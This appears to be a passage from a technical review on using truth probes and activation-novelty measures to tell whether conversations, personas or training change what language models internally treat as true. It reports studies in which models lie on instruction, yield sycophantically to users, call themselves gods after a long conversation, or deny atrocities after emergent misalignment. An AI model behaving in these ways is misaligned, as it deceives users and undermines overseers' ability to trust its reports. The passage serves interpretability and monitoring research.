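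$$E=\tfrac12\left[(M_{10}-M_{00})+(M_{11}-M_{01})\right],\qquad P=\tfrac12\left[(M_{01}-M_{00})+(M_{11}-M_{10})\right].$$

The choice of control can reverse the conclusion. When Qwen3-8B chose between opposing a claim, supporting it and staying uncertain, pressure appeared to move its choices opposite to the direction of the pressure, by $-0.13$ on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, compared with a conversation in which someone encouraged the model to weigh the evidence. The effect of the same pressure was $+0.08$ compared with a conversation in which the person gave no guidance. Averaging across scenarios can also hide an effect. Evidence seemed to have almost no effect on the probabilities that Llama 3.1-8B reported, because the effect tended to be positive in scenarios where the evidence supported the claim and negative in many where it opposed it.

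Guo and Cui also simulated two artificial respondents with the same total response to pressure, 0.9. In one, 0.8 came from a changed judgment and 0.1 from extra accommodation when expressing that judgment. In the other, these amounts were reversed. The method recovered the split when it had a measurement of the judgment before its expression, but only the total when it didn't. Replies alone therefore can't separate a state change from surface responsiveness, however well the conversations are matched. In a real model, the activation probe has to supply this measurement, and it does so only if it tracks judgment.

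### Why the conversation is the unit

A single chat can yield thousands of activations, but they are not independent evidence because they share one objection, one set of replies and one history. If that objection is unusually effective, the activations at every later token will show the effect.

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them discuss a choice between two options for ten rounds. The choices came from five datasets of up to 300 scenarios each, on subjects such as management dilemmas and international survey questions. The models were versions of Ministral, Qwen and Gemma with 9 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers recorded activations at the token where a model committed to an option, 85% of the way through its layers, and fitted a direction separating agreement with the other copy from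 disagreement. They analysed only conversations that began in disagreement.

They then measured how much of the variation in this internal agreement remained among conversations at the same turn. The measure, which has a maximum of 1, was between 0.90 and 0.99 for every combination of model and dataset. Squaring it gives the share of the variance that was unrelated to how far the conversation had progressed, which was 81% to 98%. Within a conversation, internal agreement switched between rising and falling at 54% to 71% of turns on average, but each copy changed its stated choice only 0.3 to 2.5 times per conversation, depending on the model.

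A series of independent random numbers changes direction at about two-thirds of its points, so much of this movement could be noise in the probe. Noise would also push the measure of variation across conversations towards 1. The figures therefore don't prove that each conversation has its own stable course, but whether the variation comes from noise or from real differences, one conversation is a poor guide.

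When the researchers averaged over conversations, however, internal agreement rose with the rate of stated agreement for most combinations of model and dataset. As a check, they shuffled the agreement labels for Ministral and fitted a new direction. The match to stated agreement fell from 0.67 to 0.42, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than predicting a flat line. They also found that after a copy changed its answer to match the other, its activations remained distinguishable from those in conversations where the copies had agreed from the start, though less so with each turn. This may mean that the internal change lags behind the words. But the two groups of conversations also contain different text, because only one group includes an argument, and the comparison doesn't control for that.

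The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to calculate one difference per conversation and then repeatedly draw whole conversations at random, as Li and colleagues do. Guo and Cui draw whole scenarios, since conversations about the same scenario share its peculiarities. Running each scenario three times measures it more precisely but doesn't add scenarios. Repetition is worthwhile even when the model's random sampling is switched off. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their largest single-reply edits under those settings, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

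### A worked subtraction

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher measures the truth margin on questions about sound and space in 30 conversations where a user argues that sound crosses a vacuum. Each has two controls of the same length, one about soup and one that tells the model to answer falsely. The averages are:

| Conversation | Margin before | Margin after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
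| Argument about sound | +6.0 | −1.0 | −7.0 |
| Unrelated talk | +6.0 | +5.5 | −0.5 |
| Instruction to answer falsely | +6.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 |

The argument lowered the margin by $7.0-0.5=6.5$ more than unrelated talk did, and by $7.0-2.0=5.0$ more than the instruction did. Subtracting both controls would count any effect of length twice, because the instruction conversation is as long as the others and its change of $-2.0$ already includes that effect.

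With the effect of a bare instruction removed, the argument lowered the margin by 5.0 on average, from 6.0 to $+1.0$. This suggests that the argument brought true and false answers much closer together without reversing them. A reversal appears only in the raw margin, which ended below zero. This calculation assumes that the effects of the instruction and the argument add up, which they may not. The researcher could check by giving both together and seeing whether the margin falls by the sum of their separate effects. The researcher would still need a story control to find out whether the claims have the same effect when nobody presents them as true.

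The average may also not match any single conversation. Suppose the remainder was $-7.5$ in 20 of them and zero in the other 10, which again averages $-5.0$. Then the adjusted margin reversed in the 20, ending at $-1.5$, while in the other 10 the argument had no more effect than the instruction.

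## Measuring whether what the model treats as true has moved

The margins in that subtraction are meaningful only if the probe tracks what the model treats as true. Two experiments from 2026 applied truth probes to models whose replies had clearly changed, and their results seem to conflict. Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation could reverse a probe's scores, so that false answers scored as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play people such as Charles Darwin, and the probe's scores for those people's mistaken beliefs hardly rose (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*).

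### From labelled statements to a score

To train a truth probe on labelled statements or answers, a researcher uses logistic regression to find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make the score of an activation $h$

$$\phi(h)=w\cdot h+b$$

positive for true items and negative for false ones, as far as possible. An activation can contain more numbers than the training set has items, so some weights would fit by coincidence. Researchers limit this with a penalty on large weights, and they check the probe on items left out of the training. After that, the weights stay fixed. The probe will return a score for any activation, including one from a conversation unlike anything in its training data.

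In terms of these weights, one question contributes the following to the truth margin:

$$\phi(h_{\text{true}})-\phi(h_{\text{false}})=w\cdot(h_{\text{true}}-h_{\text{false}}).$$

The constant cancels, and so does anything the conversation adds equally to both activations. Suppose "No" scores +4 and "Yes" scores −3 on the question about sound in a vacuum, a margin of 7. If a long chat lowers both scores by 5, they become −1 and −8. The margin is still 7, even though the probe now classes both answers as false. If the scores later reach −2 and −1, the margin is −1, and "Yes" now scores higher than "No".

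Sturgeon and colleagues tested single statements, with no opposite answer to subtract, so they used calibrated lift. Let $\mu_F$ and $\mu_T$ be the average scores of a reference set of false and true statements. The calibrated score of a statement $s$, and its lift, are

$$c(s)=\frac{\phi(s)-\mu_F}{\mu_T-\mu_F},\qquad \text{lift}(s)=c_{\text{after}}(s)-c_{\text{before}}(s).$$

If the averages are −4 for false statements and +4 for true ones, a false statement that moves from −3 to −1 goes from 0.125 to 0.375, a lift of 0.25. A lift of 1 would move a statement from the false average to the true average. These values are not probabilities. Unlike the margin, lift is sensitive to shifts that affect all scores. If a prompt lowers every score and the researcher keeps the old averages, every statement gets a negative lift.

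### Conversations that reverse the margin

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They trained their first probe on 90% of a set of generic questions, with no conversation before each question, and kept the rest for testing. Then, before the test questions, they added the opposite-day instruction followed by two examples of false answers. The gap between the probe's scores for true and false answers shrank after the instruction and reversed after the examples. The scores from a second probe, which separated ethical from unethical answers, reversed too.

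In ordinary training data, the true answer is also the one the model is expected to give, so a probe can learn either property or a mix of the two. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one activation coordinate is +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, another is +1 for expected answers and −1 for unexpected ones, and the probe weights them 1 and 2. In a normal chat, the true answer scores 3 and the false one −3, a margin of 6. On opposite day, when the model is expected to give the false answer, the truth coordinate stays the same, but the true answer scores −1 and the false one +1, a margin of −2.

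In their later experiments, the researchers used a probe trained partly on opposite-day examples, which were still labeled according to the facts. Gemma answered only 11.8% of the general science questions correctly on opposite day, yet true answers still scored higher than false ones along the new probe's direction. The replies changed while this internal quantity did not, though the researchers had selected it for its stability.

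A stable score on opposite day shows that the facts are still decodable, but not that the model still treats them as true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Llama 3.3 70B, telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and giving it true and false statements. Probes trained on ordinary truths of five kinds, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, could barely separate the two groups, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the data together separated them well. But Ying and colleagues had labelled the true statements in this test as lies, because they broke the user's expectation, while Lampinen and colleagues labelled by the facts. Joint training worked with both conventions, although on different models, so a probe can apparently learn to follow either the facts or the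 expectation, depending on its labels.

The main experiments used two longer conversations. One, which Shanahan and Singler had published in 2024, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, which a Gemini model wrote, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both to Gemma. In each case the margin for questions on the topic turned negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it was. They also recorded how often Gemma itself answered correctly:

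| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

On the topics of the conversations, the answers and the probe changed together, so more than the replies changed. Identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", count as generic, but accuracy on them fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakras conversation. That conversation includes claims about what the speaker is, so the drop supports the idea that the shift follows its content.

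The researchers picked the layer partly by how well the probe separated generic questions after the target conversations. This favours the finding that generic questions stay stable, because a layer where those scores collapsed was unlikely to be chosen. Their layer-by-layer results reduce this worry, since the reversal for on-topic questions appears as soon as the probe can read truth reliably, a little over a third of the way through the network, and persists in later layers.

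The margin reversed in a similar way when the researchers had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could, so the result doesn't depend on Gemma reading replies written by someone else. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. If what the model treats as true had changed lastingly, the margin would not reverse with every message. Lampinen and colleagues see these swings as a sign of role-play, but a probe that tracked whatever the current speaker had just asserted would also swing, whether or not the model was playing a role.

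A single exchange could also undo part of the shift. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model that it had been under evaluation and asking it to review its answers, followed by a scripted reply in which it criticised those answers. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the truth but did not become clearly positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that criticising itself made the model less confident, but the probe may instead have worked less well in that context. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put supporting, contradicting and irrelevant sentences before a statement and found that truth probes often responded even to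 contexts that should make no difference to whether it is true.

Fiction had less effect. A story about a civilisation living inside the Sun barely changed the margin for questions on that subject. A story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious had a larger effect, but still much less than the conversation did. The stories covered similar claims, so mentioning a claim is not enough to reverse the margin. In the conversations, the model also asserted the claims as its own over several turns.

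The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day. The researchers couldn't test it on the longer conversations because it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right to begin with, which is no better than guessing. They also tried the label-free method of Burns and colleagues on Gemma. It reversed on the conversation topics as well, but after a conversation it often did worse than chance on generic questions.

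In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma at the token just before its answer, along a direction that predicts whether the right answer is "Yes". On the chakra questions, this pushed Gemma towards "Yes" when there was no conversation in the context, but towards "No" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, the steering had much the same effect before and after the conversation. The truth probe reads a different token, so this experiment can't show whether Gemma uses the information behind the truth margin. But it does show that a steering vector tested on short prompts can, later in a conversation, have the opposite effect from the one a developer intends.

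### Characters whose false beliefs barely move

Sturgeon and colleagues started from a simple contrast. Darwin would have accepted that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which is false. He would have rejected many other false claims about the same subjects. If playing Darwin changes what a model treats as true, its truth scores should rise for the first kind of claim and not the second. The researchers used 15 historical personas, of which ten were real people and five were types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they generated 120 statements in each of several categories:

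| Category | True today? | Would the persona accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | No | Yes |
| Era-false | No | No |
| Era-true | Yes | Yes |
| Era-disbelieved | Yes | No |

Other sets covered modern facts and falsehoods, absurd claims, and facts true in any period. The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements, because both are false and cover matching topics.

They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B and induced the personas in four ways. A system prompt described the character. In-context examples gave up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life without naming the person. Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training, a longer procedure, starts from a written account of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer replies that fit this account over its own out-of-character replies,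 then trains it on self-descriptions written in character.

The fifth intervention, emergent misalignment, served as a case where the model's internals do change. In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Here, a Llama model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions, up from zero before the training.

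With the system prompt, Llama answered every identity question as the character, and after fine-tuning it did so 98.4% of the time. With 32 biographical examples, it did so 50.4% of the time, ranging from zero for some obscure people to between 80% and 100% for famous ones. So if the truth scores don't rise under the system prompt or fine-tuning, it isn't because Llama failed to adopt the persona.

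The researchers trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from a collection by Marks and Tegmark. They presented each test statement as a user message and read the activation at its last token. Two further tests, which they adapted from Slocum and colleagues, looked at behaviour. In one, the model has already asserted a false claim and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the model answers a new question whose answer depends on the claim. For Llama, the three kinds of training gave these results:

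| Training | Lift of false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning, era-believed claims had a calibrated score of 0.43, slightly below the midpoint between false and true, while era-true claims scored 0.86. The model defended era-true claims 64.9% of the time. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character, so dropping the role doesn't explain the low rate of defence.

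The lifts in the table are less comparable than they look. The figure for Open Character Training is the lift of era-believed claims minus that of era-false ones at layer 30, and it is +0.20 at layer 56. The lift for emergent misalignment is the average of two categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for those who committed them, while its behavioural rates cover all 13 categories of claim. Averaging the lifts that Sturgeon and colleagues list for Llama over all 13 gives about +0.11. The lift was 0.29 for atrocity denial and 0.16 for conspiracy theories, but only 0.01 for ordinary factual falsehoods. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates even in the categories where the lift was close to zero, so a high rate of defence can come from a general refusal to back down.

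Among the fine-tuned personas, a claim's probe score correlated weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended the claim, and the correlation was positive for 14 of the 15 personas. The model defended about 7% of the claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

Prompting also affected the scores, but it did not make false beliefs look true. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered Llama's raw scores in every category, including plain facts. It lowered scores for era-false claims by 1.88 and for era-believed claims by 0.91. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference between these two drops a protection gap, and at layer 56 it was 0.86. On Qwen's calibrated scale, the gap was only 0.033 for both the system prompt and the in-context examples. Scores for true claims that the persona would have rejected did not drop significantly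 relative to scores for true claims it would have accepted.

On Llama, part of the effect of in-context examples came from having any text in the context. With 32 examples about the right person, the gap at layer 30 was 0.88. It was 0.67 with examples drawn from the other personas and 0.33 with neutral facts written in the style of Wikipedia. On Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap. Without these controls, the researchers would have credited the persona with Llama's whole gap of 0.88, although only 0.55 remains after subtracting the effect of the neutral text.

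### When the direction itself turns

A fixed probe assumes that truth continues to lie along the direction it lay along during training. Suppose true and false statements are a distance $d$ apart along the probe's direction. During a conversation, the line that separates them turns by an angle $\theta$, but the distance stays the same. The fixed probe then measures

$$d\cos\theta.$$

If the direction that separates true from false statements rotates by 60 degrees, the gap between their scores on a fixed probe falls to half its original size. At 90 degrees the gap disappears, and at 180 degrees it fully reverses. In each case, the model still separates the statements as well as before. A fixed probe can also miss a real change, because movement at right angles to the probe's direction doesn't change its score.

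Retraining the probe in the new context brings a different risk. If the researcher includes the disputed claims and labels them by the facts, logistic regression may find a direction that gives the true ones higher scores even if the model now treats the false ones as true. So the researcher has to retrain on undisputed statements and keep the disputed ones for testing. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for the models they had trained.

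The researchers needed to retrain the probe because training the model had turned the truth direction considerably. The cosine similarity between the original probe and one retrained after emergent misalignment was 0.58 for Llama, 0.49 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.35 for Qwen 2.5 14B, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. To check whether retraining the probe had created the lift for atrocity denial, they also scored the misaligned models with the original probe and the original averages. The lift still went up, from 0.29 to 0.48 on Llama and from 0.16 to 0.52 on Qwen 3 8B, so retraining was not the cause. They describe this check only for the two atrocity categories. A general drift in the scores of all false statements could account for some of the increase.

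The amount of rotation in a model's truth direction is a poor measure of how far its view of the facts has changed. At layer 56, Open Character Training turned Llama's truth direction further (an average cosine of 0.40) than emergent misalignment did (0.58), although the atrocity claims moved further than the personas' beliefs. The average cosine for persona fine-tuning at that layer was 0.82. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment reshapes its view of the world, but they compare the 0.58 with a cosine of 0.97 for persona fine-tuning that comes from layer 30.

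The choice of probe can affect the result more than the choice of training. For Llama after Open Character Training, the gap between era-believed and era-false claims at layer 56 was 0.04 with the original probe and its original averages, 0.20 with a retrained probe, and 0.39 with the original direction but averages recalculated on the trained model. The last figure is probably so large because true and false statements now lie closer together along the original direction, so the same movement is a larger share of the distance between them. All three readings are positive, but a researcher with only one of them could have called the change negligible or substantial, depending on the probe.

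Cosines themselves can mislead. Ying and colleagues trained probes on one kind of truth and tested them on another, and found that ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in how well they transferred. A version that takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

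Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records this variation. Two probes with weights $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$ have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they look like opposites. But if the activations vary only in the first coordinate, the two probes rank every statement identically, and their adjusted cosine is 1. A cosine of 0.35 therefore doesn't prove that the old probe has stopped working. Researchers should also check how well that probe still separates undisputed truths from falsehoods.

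All of these rotations came from training, which doesn't happen during an ordinary chat. Yang, Chan and colleagues (*Representations in Motion*, 2026) found that an instruction can turn the direction without changing the weights. They gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements under an honest prompt and under prompts telling it to lie, such as "Give answers that oppose what is true." At each layer, they measured the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, and compared the results for the honest and lying prompts. In the early layers where true and false statements first separated, the two directions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9 of 32, the direction under the lying prompts began to turn, and in the late layers it pointed almost opposite to the honest one.

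They measured rotation as the largest fall in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half, which can be at most 2. It averaged 1.45 over 148 lying prompts. To find out how much rotation could arise by chance, they shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times, and hardly any shuffle produced as much. The same pattern appeared when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view, so rotation is not specific to lying.

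The evidence is weaker for sycophancy, the case closest to a user's objection. Yang and colleagues told the model to agree with the user and then had the user state a wrong opinion. The lines turned by 1.16 on average, but shuffling the labels produced a turn at least that large 63% of the time. Wrong answers that came from ignorance were supposed to show no rotation, but they averaged a statistically significant 0.88. The measure therefore separates deliberate reversals from other errors less cleanly than the pictures of the lying condition suggest.

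Yang and colleagues looked for causes by copying the output of individual attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel, from lying runs into honest ones. Copying a few heads in the middle layers shifted the answer towards the lie. Copying more of these heads increased the shift in the answer and the rotation, while copying random heads did almost nothing. They conclude that the behaviour and the rotation share a cause, but do not claim that the rotation produces the lie.

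When a model lies on instruction, a fixed probe scores the facts correctly at an early layer but reverses the scores at a late one, within the same pass through the network. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the scores for on-topic answers were already reversed at the first layers where the probe could read truth. If both findings held for the same model and token, a correct early reading could help identify pretence. So far, the findings come from different models, and Lampinen and colleagues read the activation after the answer was already in the text.

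A probe's output can also change when nothing about the facts is in dispute. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to tell Qwen 2.5 7B's correct first answers from its incorrect ones, then froze the probe and asked the model to answer again. On questions where the model stayed wrong, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for questions left out of its training. Most of these second answers repeated the first word for word. The probe's output reflected whether the model kept its answer, and a researcher could easily have mistaken the rise for growing confidence in the answer. The effect replicated on Llama 3 8B but not on four other models.

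Gradual drift over a conversation is harder to measure. Simhi and colleagues fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of their debates between two copies of a model. Each turn's direction was most similar to those of neighboring turns, which is consistent with the direction moving steadily. They therefore fitted one direction to all turns together, which gives a consistent measure but averages over any movement.

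These results raise a problem for Sturgeon and colleagues' finding on prompting. They retrained the probe for models whose weights had changed, but kept the original probe for prompts and in-context examples because these leave the weights unchanged. They checked that it still worked in the chat format, where it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56 of Llama. At layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance, so the raw scores from layer 30 are weak evidence. They don't describe the same check with a persona prompt. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* suggests that this check could matter, because directions for traits such as assertiveness differed with the persona set by the prompt, and probes worked less well as a result. If prompting also changed the truth direction, the small movement that Sturgeon and colleagues measured under prompting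 could be an underestimate.

### Why the two results differ

Neither team ran the other's test, so any explanation of the difference is an analysis of the designs and not a finding. The designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues (prompting) |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A conversation that asserts the tested claims | A description of a character, or facts about a life |
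| Token | "Yes" or "No" after a question | The last token of a statement |
| Speaker of the claim | The model | The user |
| Test items | Questions on the conversation's topic | General beliefs of the period |
| Probe training | Questions in chat format, with and without opposite day | Plain statements outside any chat |
| Models | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B |
| Measure | Margin between opposite answers | Shift on a scale from false to true |

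Model size is an unlikely explanation. Larger Gemma models moved more, so if size were the cause, Llama 70B should have moved more too. A difference between model families could still explain the result.

Whether the user or the model makes the statement probably isn't decisive either. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the statements in the model's turn, and the results did not change significantly. The speaker could have mattered because a user's statement is something for the model to assess, whereas a "Yes" in the model's own turn commits the character it is playing.

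The token and the probe's training data may matter more. A probe trained on ordinary chats and read at "Yes" or "No" can easily confuse the true answer with the expected one, and opposite-day examples remove only one form of that confusion. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe seems less prone to it. They trained another probe to separate claims believed in the character's era from claims considered false then. It was 95.2% accurate, so the model encodes what the character would accept. This second probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine of −0.003.

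The contrast is partly due to the difference in measures. A margin can shrink because the true answer's score falls, even if the false one's never rises, and lift on false claims would miss this. Under the system prompt, the raw scores of era-true claims fell by 1.61 and those of era-believed claims by 0.91, so the distance between true claims and the persona's false beliefs narrowed by 0.70 although no false belief scored higher. These figures come from layer 30 and have the weakness already mentioned. The measures can't explain all of the contrast, because a complete reversal like the one on chakras would show up on either measure.

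The most important difference seems to be in the context and the test items. The chakras conversation had the model repeatedly assert claims about chakras, and the questions then tested those claims. A prompt that describes Darwin's manner and the limits of his knowledge doesn't mention the aether. Lampinen and colleagues' own comparisons fit this explanation. The margin on generic questions held, fiction had little effect, and accuracy on identity questions fell only slightly after the conversation about consciousness but sharply after the one in which the speaker claimed to be a god. On this account, the two results are compatible because taking on a character changes little about how the model represents claims nobody has raised, while asserting a claim in character changes how the model represents it for as long as the character keeps asserting it.

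No study appears to have applied both readings to one conversation, though the experiment would be small. A researcher could replay the chakras conversation to Gemma and then split it into two copies. In one, the researcher would ask whether chakras have the powers described and read the activation at "Yes" and at "No". In the other, the user would state the same claim, and the researcher would read the activation at its last token. Both readings would need probes that still separated undisputed facts from falsehoods at that point in the conversation. If only the first reading reversed, the conversation would have changed the answer the character gives but left the model's assessment of the claim largely unchanged. If both reversed, the change would extend beyond the answer, and Sturgeon and colleagues' result would apply only to beliefs that the context never mentions.

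## Measuring activation patterns that are new

An argument about sound in a vacuum might change something that a truth probe does not measure, such as how readily the model accepts the user's factual claims, without changing the truth margin. Measures of novelty could still detect that change because they compare whole activations, though "new" can mean several things.

An activation can be new in three ways. It can be unlike the ones the model usually computes. This may be true throughout a chat in Swahili, even if each sentence follows naturally from the one before. An activation can also be hard to predict from earlier ones in the same conversation, as when a user arguing about physics suddenly makes an ordinary request for a soup recipe. Or it can combine familiar features that rarely occur together, as might happen when an explanation compares a vacuum to a very thin soup.

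### Unlike the model's usual activations

The simplest measure is distance from the average. A researcher collects activations from a large set of reference texts and computes their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how they vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation $h$ is

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ converts raw differences into standard deviations. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An activation 10 above the mean on the first coordinate has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable, while one 10 above the mean on the second has a distance of 10.

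A very small distance can be as unusual as a very large one. With 2,500 uncorrelated, normally distributed coordinates, the squared distance is a sum of 2,500 terms that average 1 each. The sum is usually close to 2,500, so the distance is nearly always between 48 and 52. An activation at the mean would have a distance of zero and the highest probability density, yet the model would almost never produce it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this mismatch as a basic limitation of using likelihood to detect unusual inputs. It is safer to check how a distance ranks among those of the reference texts.

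Averaging activations over a whole reply can also hide changes within it. *AP-OOD* (2026) illustrates this with two sets of texts that have the same average activations but different individual ones. If a coordinate is 3 above its starting value for the first half of a reply and 3 below it for the second, its average equals the starting value. To catch a brief change, a researcher has to score each token separately.

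*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tested Mahalanobis distance as a detector on six chat models. It used about 206,000 harmless examples per model as the reference set and checked whether harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks looked unusual. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance scored 0.89 on average for the five larger models. A probe trained on labelled harmful examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless examples, the distance detected between 41% and 64% of the harmful ones, depending on the model.

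A single mean and covariance describe one cloud of points. If activations form two clusters, one around −5 and one around +5, an activation at 0 falls in the gap between them but sits exactly at the overall mean. A mixture of local Gaussians handles this case by giving each cluster $k$ its own centre $\mu_k$, covariance $C_k$ and weight $\pi_k$:

$$p(h)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(h\mid\mu_k,C_k).$$

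The novelty score is then $-\log p(h)$, which is high where the mixture assigns little probability. Chen and colleagues tested a mixture of this kind too. It averaged 0.90, and on two of the six models it beat every other method that doesn't use labels.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained much larger mixtures, with up to 32,000 clusters, on 100 million activations each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. To make this practical, they let each cluster vary freely in only ten directions and added a shared noise term. Some clusters covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films or emotions. They used the mixtures to steer models and to find which parts of an activation affect behaviour. The same density formula would give a novelty score, but they did not test it for that purpose.

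A diffusion model makes even fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such models on one billion activations from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They mixed each activation $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions,

$$z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\epsilon,$$

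and trained a network to predict $\epsilon-z_0$ from the mixture. Running the process in reverse turns pure noise into artificial activations, which looked nearly identical to real ones when plotted along their two main directions of variation. If the network makes unusually large errors on an activation, the activation is probably unlike its training data. The researchers suggest this use only as future work, by analogy with image models, and their own tests concerned steering and probing. A related result gives some reason for caution. For models that control robots, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compared Mahalanobis distance with a score from a similar generative model as a sign that a task was failing. The generative score was inconsistent across tasks, and the paper recommends the simpler distance as a default.

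All of these measures compare an activation with activations from a general collection of text. A soup recipe in the middle of the vacuum argument would get a low score because recipes are common, even though nothing in the conversation led up to it.

### Not predictable from this conversation

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, began by asking how much of an activation the preceding ones can account for. They took the activation $x_t$ at the same position $t$ in many texts and found the combination of preceding activations that came closest to each one. If $c_t$ is that combination, the share of variance explained is

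$$\frac{\sum_d \operatorname{var}(c_{t,d})}{\sum_d \operatorname{var}(x_{t,d})},$$

where $d$ runs over the coordinates and the variance is taken across texts. With 500 tokens of context, the share reached up to 80%.

The fit uses the current activation to choose the best combination of earlier ones, so the 80% doesn't measure how accurately earlier activations forecast the next one. A larger context also raises the figure simply because it provides more activations to combine. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 coordinates, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance of a random vector, and 2,304 independent ones would capture all of it. A persuasion experiment therefore needs a comparison with 500 tokens from an unrelated conversation, which would show how much of the 80% depends on this particular context.

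Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues built on this observation, splits every activation into a predictable and a novel component. It uses a dictionary $D$ of directions, as a sparse autoencoder does, and works in four steps:

1. It encodes each activation as a list of non-negative feature strengths, $v_i=\text{ReLU}(D^{\top}x_i)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
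2. An attention step $f$ combines the earlier lists, giving more weight to those that match the current one: $z_{p,t}=f(v_1,\dots,v_{t-1};\,v_t)$. The predictable component is $x_{p,t}=Dz_{p,t}$.
3. It subtracts this component and encodes what remains, $z_{n,t}=\sigma\big(D^{\top}(x_t-Dz_{p,t})\big)$, where $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest features. The novel component is $x_{n,t}=Dz_{n,t}$.
4. Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention step so that the two components together rebuild the activation, by minimising

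$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-D(z_{p,t}+z_{n,t})\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z_{n,t}).$$

The last term penalises the novel code for using many features, while the predictable code can use any number without penalty.

The researchers trained the system on one billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. It rebuilt activations about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the two components were almost at right angles. Their relative size depends heavily on the measure:

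| Text | Share of length, predictable | Share of length, novel | Variance explained, predictable | Variance explained, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76.2% | 23.5% | 11% | 64% |
| Web text | 80.5% | 19.5% | 17% | 66% |
| Computer code | 74.2% | 26.0% | 14% | 65% |

A component can account for most of an activation's length but little of its variance. For example, if activations alternate between (100, 3) and (100, −3), the first coordinate accounts for nearly all of their length and the second for all of their variance. The predictable component is similarly large and slow to change. Lubana and colleagues describe its share of length, about 80%, as in line with their earlier figure of 80%, but the earlier figure was a share of variance. The predictable component explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while a version of the system trained with prediction alone explained 29% to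 40%. A researcher who reports that "a fifth of the activation was new" therefore has to say whether that means a fifth of its length or of its variance.

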